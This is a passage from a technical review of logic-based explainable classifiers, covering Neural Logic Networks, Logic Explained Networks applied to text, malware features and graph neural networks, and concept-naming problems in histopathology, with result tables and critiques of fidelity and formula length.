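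LogicCBM also responds more strongly to corrections. The researchers took misclassified birds, replaced the most misleading concept or gate output with its true value, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct species. Among the birds whose prediction became correct, the average rise was 0.52 for LogicCBM and 0.21 for the linear head.

The advantage over extracting rules from a LEN is that the gates and weights shown to the user are the ones that produce the prediction, so fidelity is not a concern. But the user now sees a weighted sum of many small rules instead of a rule for the class, and no single one decides the answer. For example, one gate for the ringed kingfisher is the rule that a spotted wing pattern implies black upper parts. This rule is also true of every bird without a spotted wing pattern, so the reader can learn little about kingfishers from it without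 knowing its weight and those of the other gates.

### Neural Logic Networks: a formula as the network

The networks in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) avoid the weighted sum. They have one layer of AND nodes, which can negate concepts, followed by one layer of OR nodes. This is the structure of a DNF formula, so the trained network can be read directly as a list of rules.

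Each input to an AND node has a weight A between −1 and 1. A positive weight means that the concept should be present, and a negative one that it should be absent. The node multiplies one factor per concept:

1 − A(1 − c) if A is positive, and 1 − |A|c if A is negative.

A weight of 1 gives the factor c, a weight of −1 gives 1 − c, and a weight of 0 gives 1, which leaves the concept out. If the weights are 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy", the factors for a light ball that is not green are 1, 1 and 0.85, so the node outputs 0.85. For a light green ball, the output is 0.35 × 0.85, or 0.30. Weights like these are hard to put into words, so after training the program replaces every weight with −1, 0 or 1, one at a time, and keeps whichever value gives the lower loss on the training data. The example weights could become 1, −1 and 0, which means "ball AND NOT green" and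 gives an output of 1 for the first ball and 0 for the second. Further steps remove weights and rules that don't help.

Replacing the weights can lower accuracy, just as extracting rules can. But people use the simplified network itself, so its published scores already include the loss, and its rules always give the same predictions as the network.

Each rule also has a reliability between 0 and 1, estimated as the share of the training samples it covers that belong to the class. LEN formulas have no such figure. The combined probabilities need some caution because the network combines reliabilities as if the rules were independent. If two rules with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 both apply, the network's probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 98%. If both rules cover mostly the same patients, the second adds little evidence and the true probability may be closer to 90%. Perreault and colleagues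 acknowledge that the independence assumption is false in most practical cases.

The tests used tabular data, without an image encoder. The comparison below includes the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which has similar AND and OR nodes but ends in a linear layer, and XGBoost, an accurate but opaque method that combines many decision trees. Scores are F1 percentages from five-fold cross-validation.

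| Dataset | Neural Logic Network | RRL | XGBoost | Rules in Neural Logic Network | Rules in RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 100 | 99.91 | 8.0 | 313.6 |
| Chess endgames | 99.31 | 99.47 | 99.34 | 9.2 | 461.8 |
| Monk's second problem | 79.22 | 95.26 | 87.85 | 18.6 | 101.0 |
| Kidney disease | 98.08 | 98.91 | 99.03 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Wine | 94.44 | 95.58 | 98.22 | 29.4 | 38.6 |
| Adult (income) | 65.38 | 80.31 | 70.47 | 69.2 | 2,855.2 |
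| Balance scale (numbers) | 57.54 | 73.86 | 66.86 | 94.2 | 691.6 |
| Balance scale (categories) | 53.75 | 78.84 | 66.86 | 71.8 | 169.2 |

The method does best when a short logical rule exists. In tic-tac-toe, where the task is to tell from the final board whether × has won, the network found exactly the eight winning lines. RRL was just as accurate but needed more than 300 rules. On Monk's second problem, an artificial task, the Neural Logic Network recovered about half of the 15 correct rules.

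It does much worse when the answer depends on comparing quantities. A balance scale tips to the side where weight times distance is larger, and listing this as rules can take all 625 cases in the dataset. The linear layer of RRL gives it 16 to 25 more points there, at the cost of many more rules and a weighted sum that is hard to read. This is the same trade-off that LogicCBM makes. (RRL's lead of ten points over XGBoost on the income data is surprising for a method of this kind, and may mean that the F1 scores were not all averaged in the same way.)

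Neither group compared its logic-based head with the entropy network in these experiments, and neither used MIMIC-II or V-Dem. The Neural Logic Network is also unstable, like the entropy network. Its training starts from random weights, and one run on tic-tac-toe replaced the rules for the two diagonals with "no ○ anywhere on the diagonal". The replacement gives the same answers on the boards in the dataset. Training is also slow because testing each weight requires another pass through the data.

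Its medical rules need the same caution as those from MIMIC-II. On the kidney data, four rules classified all 400 patients correctly, and one of them predicts chronic kidney disease for anyone with diabetes. Perreault and colleagues selected these rules on the same 400 patients and warn against treating them as exact.

They also trained a network to detect attacks on computer systems, using test data with 16 types of attack that are missing from the training data. The 24 rules read from it had an F1 score of 99.73% on the training data and 81.37% on the test data. The 37 rules from an older method, Logical Analysis of Data, scored lower on the training data, at 95.94%, but recognised more of the new attacks and scored 84.78% on the test data.

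## Formulas over words, graph patterns and program features

Barbiero and colleagues gave the entropy network at most 108 concepts, all named in advance. Later studies applied LENs to text and computer programs, which can have thousands of named features, and to graphs, where an algorithm had to learn the concepts and did not name them.

### Words as concepts

*Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) applies the entropy-based LEN to questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The concepts are words, and the classes are the site's tags, such as "C#" and "Python".

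Negated literals caused problems in formulas over words. In one example, the model tagged a question about which .NET collection to use as "C#", although the word "C#" did not occur in it. The original method explained this prediction as ¬C# ∧ .NET. The word "C#" has a high relevance score for the tag, so the explanation included its absence, although this did not support the prediction. The modified method, LENᵖ, flips each word in the explanation from present to absent or the reverse, and keeps the word only if the flip lowers the tag's probability. For this question, it keeps only ".NET".

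Flipping one word at a time can also remove too much. Suppose either of two words is enough to make the model certain, and a question contains both. Flipping either word alone doesn't change the model's output, so LENᵖ drops both and the explanation is empty. Exact ties like this should be rare in a network with sigmoid outputs, but near-ties may make the choice of words arbitrary.

For the class formula, LENᵖ tries every combination of the top k conjunctions, with k between 3 and 10, and keeps the one that is most accurate on validation data. Ten conjunctions give 1,023 combinations. LENᵖ is now part of the PyTorch, Explain! library, whose single-class function searches the same way.

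Jain and colleagues compared their method with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs on similar inputs, giving each word a weight. In one test, they used every method to explain the same random forest on three tags. They flipped words in order of importance and tracked the tag's probability. A small area under the resulting curve means the explanation ranked the decisive words first. In a second test, they planted two meaningless features in the training data, mostly in C# questions, and checked whether the explanation of the whole model revealed them.

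| Method | Area under the curve | Planted features found, weaker bias | Planted features found, stronger bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENᵖ | 0.05 | 80% | 95% |
| Original LEN | 0.50 | 10% | 55% |
| LIME, discretised input | 0.44 | 5% | 25% |
| LIME, other input | 0.39 | 0% | 0% |

The first test favours LENᵖ because LENᵖ has already flipped each word and removed those whose flip didn't lower the probability. The second is better evidence because the researchers knew what the model had wrongly learned. The original extraction method worked poorly on text in both tests, and did worse than LIME in the first.

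In a third test, changing the inputs by up to 0.02 never changed the LEN explanations, but it did change LIME's. This is weak evidence of quality, because such a small change can't affect a thresholded concept unless its score is almost exactly at the threshold, and an explanation that was the same for every input would also pass.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people could use the formulas, which the original LEN papers had not done. They asked 26 people, 23 of them with experience in machine learning or computer science, to find a word that kept a classifier from generalising. The word was "add", which the researchers had inserted into half of the C# training questions. Twenty-two people found it with the LEN formula and 16 with LIME. When asked which of two classifiers would generalise better, 19 chose correctly with the formulas and 13 with LIME. For single predictions, people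 found the two kinds of explanation about equally easy to understand. The survey was small and did not vary the length of the formulas, so it can't show how long a formula people can handle.

The study does not report the length of the class formulas or their fidelity to the random forest. The LEN scored slightly below a nearly identical ordinary network when used as a classifier, and XGBoost scored higher than both.

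### Program features as concepts

Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, used 800,000 labelled Windows programs from the EMBER dataset, half of them malicious. The concepts are yes-or-no features of the program file, such as whether it has a digital signature. There are thousands of them, so the researchers first selected the most informative ones with a decision tree. The network's results on 200,000 test programs, in percent, were:

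| Features | Accuracy | Harmless programs flagged as malware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.1 | 24.5 |
| 50 | 91.3 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 92.1 | 9.0 |
| 200 | 92.3 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 92.3 | 6.5 |
| 2,000 | 92.3 | 7.4 |
| All | 87.0 | 11.8 |

With all the features, accuracy fell by more than five points, so the LEN's own mechanism for selecting concepts was evidently not enough here. Anthony and colleagues suggest that converting the features to yes-or-no values added noise. They don't specify which LEN architecture they trained, so the result can't be attributed to the entropy layer in particular.

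They call the LEN competitive with opaque models, whose published accuracies on EMBER range from 93.3% to 95.0%. The LEN makes about 50% more errors than the best of these. They also claim that it clearly outperforms other interpretable models. This holds for a group of rule learners that scored between 62% and 72% on a sample of 5,000 programs, where the LEN reached 87%. But they also report that one decision tree with 200 features did about as well as the LEN.

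Their main change is to how the class formula is built. The version they wanted to improve ranks conjunctions by their individual accuracy, which favours broad ones. In a set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless programs, suppose conjunction A is true of 700 malicious and 300 harmless ones, so on its own it classifies 70% of the programs correctly. Conjunction B is true of 200 malicious and only two harmless ones, which gives it an accuracy of 59.9%, so A ranks first. But joining conjunctions with OR can only add to the programs the formula covers, so any formula that contains A keeps its 300 false alarms and can be at most 85% accurate. Four conjunctions like B that cover different programs would together be 89.6% accurate.

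The tailored method instead filters conjunctions by precision, the share of a conjunction's matches that are malicious. It starts with the network's own precision as the minimum. If this is 92%, the method drops A, whose precision is 70%, and keeps B, whose precision is 99%. It then lowers the minimum in small steps for as long as the formula's accuracy improves, tries raising it in the same way, and finally joins the remaining conjunctions only where they improve validation accuracy. This takes one pass over the conjunctions for each minimum it tries. Trying all combinations, as LENᵖ does, would require testing more than a billion formulas for 30 conjunctions.

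The minimum precision doesn't reliably remove conjunctions that come from outliers, which is the purpose Anthony and colleagues give for it. A conjunction that is true of only one program, a malicious one, has 100% precision, so it passes the minimum and only the final validation step can exclude it.

They compared the formulas on 25,000 programs, using 5 to 30 features, and plotted the results. The tailored formulas were more accurate, more faithful and shorter than the ranked ones at every number of features. Joining the most frequent conjunctions without further selection gave the most accurate formulas, but they were far too long to read. The network needed about 100 features to reach 92% accuracy, but the comparison stopped at 30, so the study has no fidelity or length figures for the formulas of its most accurate networks.

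A cybersecurity expert found the extracted conjunctions plausible. One of them was

`has_section_high_entropy` ∧ ¬`is_dll` ∧ ¬`has_debug`.

High entropy means that part of the file looks almost random, which suggests compressed or encrypted code. The other two literals exclude shared libraries and files with debugging information. The expert recognised a typical pattern of packed malware. A reader without this training would learn little from the three short literals, so formula length alone is a poor measure of readability, even when every concept has a name.

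### GLGExplainer: learning the concepts from graphs

Graphs consist of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a graph by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Such data rarely come with a list of concepts. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, therefore learned the concepts as part of the explanation. Their method, GLGExplainer, explains a finished GNN in five steps:

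1. An existing tool, PGExplainer, scores each edge of a graph by its importance for the GNN's prediction. Removing the low-scoring edges leaves one or more small pieces.
2. A second GNN converts each piece into a list of ten numbers.
3. The program compares this list with m learned prototypes, which are also lists of ten numbers. The piece gets a 1 for the nearest prototype and a 0 for all others.
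4. Taking the maximum over all pieces of a graph gives a vector that records which prototypes occur in it.
5. An entropy-based LEN learns to predict the GNN's answer from this vector, and its truth table supplies the class formulas.

The second GNN, the prototypes and the LEN train together. Rounding to 0 or 1 would block the gradient, so training uses the rounded values for the prediction and the unrounded ones for the gradient.

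Azzolin and colleagues switched off the entropy penalty because, they argue, step 3 already concentrates each concept vector on a single concept. They use the entropy layer only to extract formulas. But a class formula can need many prototypes even when each piece has only one. On MNIST, nearly every image had exactly one true digit concept, yet the formulas for "even" and "odd" contained all ten digits. GLGExplainer's formulas stay manageable because it has only two to six prototypes per task. Its results therefore support the truth-table method but not the entropy penalty.

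Even six prototypes can give long formulas. In the BAMultiShapes task, random graphs contain up to three added shapes (a house, a grid and a wheel), and a graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of them. The published formula for class 1 has nine conjunctions and 17 literals, but it leaves out all negated literals. Restoring them gives six literals per conjunction and 54 in total. The omission also changes the meaning. As printed, "P₄" is enough for class 0 and "P₄ ∧ P₃" is enough for class 1, so a graph with both prototypes would belong to both classes.

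The rounding in step 3 helps fidelity. The LEN receives only zeros and ones and keeps every concept, so no row of its truth table can have conflicting outputs. Without the rounding, the LEN still matched the GNN well, but the score of the extracted formulas fell by more than half.

The test results, in percent, were:

| Task | Prototypes | LEN agrees with GNN | Formula accuracy | Concept purity |
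|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 6 | 96 | 96 | 87 |
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 81 | 79 | 100 |
| Hospital contacts | 4 | 85 | 85 | 78 |

The Mutagenicity dataset contains 4,337 molecules. The hospital task is to tell doctors from nurses by their contacts. Azzolin and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean the agreement between the LEN and the GNN, so it doesn't measure how often the formula agrees with the GNN. On Mutagenicity, the GNN classified about 86% of the test molecules correctly and the formula about 79%. Given these accuracies, the formula could agree with the GNN on anywhere from about 65% to 93% of the test molecules.

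The formula for mutagenic molecules reduces to "contains NO₂", a chemical group that chemists already associate with mutations. The researchers set the cutoff for important edges on this task by how well the resulting pieces matched the known groups, so the formula is only partly a discovery.

BAMultiShapes provides better evidence that the formulas describe the GNN. Graphs with all three shapes belong to class 0, but the GNN put every such graph in the training data in class 1. The extracted formula makes the same mistake, which could not have come from the labels.

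### The picture that stands for a concept

The prototypes have no names, so readers must infer each one's meaning from example pieces. Concept purity is the share of a prototype's pieces that have the most common label, such as "house". On BAMultiShapes, raising the number of prototypes from two to eight increased purity from 42% to 91%, while the LEN's agreement with the GNN rose only from 93% to 95%. A LEN can evidently match a GNN well with concepts that no single name would fit.

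To measure how this affects the reader, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, replaced each concept in a formula with the example graph shown to users, checked whether that example occurred in the test graphs, and compared the result with the GNN's prediction. GLGExplainer's fidelity was 39.0% on Mutagenicity, 31.1% on BAMultiShapes and 0% on IMDB, another graph dataset. Scores can fall below random guessing because a graph counts as wrong if it satisfies no class formula or more than one.

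These figures are compatible with those of Azzolin and colleagues. GLGExplainer assigns a piece to a prototype when their lists of numbers are close, so one prototype can cover pieces of many shapes. A formula over prototypes may therefore be accurate even though a formula over one example of each is not. But people see the example, and anyone who took it as the definition of the concept would usually predict the GNN's answer wrongly. Geng and colleagues ran this test to promote their own method, and they trained the GNNs themselves.

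That method, LogicXGNN, scored 81.4%, 82.7% and 74.2% on the same three datasets. It defines a concept by the exact shape of a node's neighbourhood and by which values in the GNN's internal representation exceed certain thresholds. Decision trees combine these concepts into rules. The method trains further trees to describe the internal values using visible features, such as the type of the central atom. The concepts still start without names, but each has a rule that a reader can check against a graph.

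### Rules for classifying papers on Cora

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) compares LogicXGNN with the paper's own method, AXSGC. Neither method uses a LEN. Unlike in the previous tasks, the model classifies single nodes instead of whole graphs. In the Cora dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the features are 1,433 words. The model is a Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), which scores each of seven topics by a weighted sum of the words in a paper and in the papers up to two citations away.

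AXSGC first finds an abductive explanation for each paper, which is a set of word occurrences that guarantees the prediction no matter which others disappear. Removing any occurrence from the set would break this guarantee. Suppose there are two topics, and four words add 3, 2, −1 and 0.5 to the predicted topic's lead. Keeping only the word that adds 3 is enough, because in the worst case the other two helpful words disappear and the harmful one stays, which leaves a lead of 2. Keeping only the word that adds 2 is also enough, with a worst-case lead of 1. The program tries removing words in a fixed order, which determines the explanation it finds.

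Each AXSGC concept then has the form "word j is part of the explanation, in a paper k citations away". A decision tree with a maximum depth of 12 learns to predict the SGC's output from these concepts, and each path through the tree is a rule.

| Dataset | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100.0% | 6 | 100.0% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
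| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

On Cora, AXSGC's rules average 8.05 conditions and LogicXGNN's average 9.41. Combining the rules for each topic into one class formula gives about 89 literals per topic for AXSGC and 427 for LogicXGNN. Even AXSGC's formulas are more than 20 times as long as the entropy network's formulas on CUB.

AXSGC's fidelity of 90.7% is not comparable with that of a LEN formula, because AXSGC's concepts depend on the prediction that its rules are supposed to reproduce. To find out whether a concept is true of a new paper, one has to run the SGC and explain its prediction first. With two topics, every word in an explanation favours the predicted topic, since keeping a word that counts against it never helps, so a single true concept would reveal the prediction. With the seven topics of Cora, a word in the explanation rules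 out only the topic that it supports least, but many words together can still reveal a lot about the prediction. By contrast, anyone can evaluate a LEN formula from the concept scores without knowing the network's prediction.

The result for LogicXGNN is also uncertain. Geng and colleagues only sketched, and did not test, a version for single nodes that joins the concepts found for each class by OR. Cavalcante and Rocha had to adapt the method, used a decision tree instead, and report one training seed. Their results suggest that minimal explanations can give far fewer rules than LogicXGNN's concepts when the trees have the same maximum depth and the model is linear. They don't show how either method would compare with a LEN, or whether the advantage holds for whole-graph classification. An entropy network in place of the tree would have to select from 3 × 1,433 = 4,299 concepts on Cora.

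The literals are also easy to misread, although every concept contains an ordinary word. A negated literal means that the word is not part of the explanation, though it may well occur in the paper.

### Concepts that experts still have to name

In medicine, unnamed concepts are a more serious obstacle. In *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks*, Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues (2023) classified images of breast tissue as normal, benign, in-situ cancer or invasive cancer. They turned each image into a graph of neighbouring cells and trained a GNN, which classified 80.7% of 78 test images correctly. They then grouped the GNN's internal values for the cells into k clusters and used these as concepts for a μ network, the LEN that prunes concepts for all classes at once.

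A concept's score is the number of cells in its cluster divided by the number in the image's largest cluster, and the concept counts as present in the formula if its score is above 0.5. If the largest cluster has 200 cells and another has 90, the second scores 0.45 and counts as absent. "Not concept 8" can therefore be true of an image with dozens of cells in that concept's cluster.

With a medium L1 penalty, the share of images the μ network classified correctly from the concepts alone rose from 71.0% with four clusters to 82.4% with 256, then fell to 73.4% with 512. The clusters also became less distinct as their number grew. Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues report that a stronger penalty improved accuracy and shortened the explanations. Their figures support the accuracy claim only from 32 clusters upwards; with four and 16, the weakest penalty did best. They give no figures for the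 length or fidelity of the formulas.

For one image of invasive cancer, the μ network's explanation named concepts 8 and 79 out of 128. The researchers looked at typical cells from each concept's cluster. The cells for concept 8 all seemed to be dividing, and those for concept 79 had unusually complex nuclei. Both would be plausible signs of cancer, but the researchers based these descriptions on a few pictures and already knew the diagnosis. They leave it to experts to name the concepts properly.

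Such names would need testing too. On CUB, researchers could compare each concept score with a label and find out how often "grey legs" was wrong, but a learned cluster has no labels. Pathologists could supply them by judging a random sample of cells from cluster 8 and from other clusters, without knowing which cluster each cell came from. If only 70% of the cells in cluster 8 were dividing, a doctor who read "concept 8" as "many dividing cells" would sometimes be misled, even by a formula that matched the network on every image.
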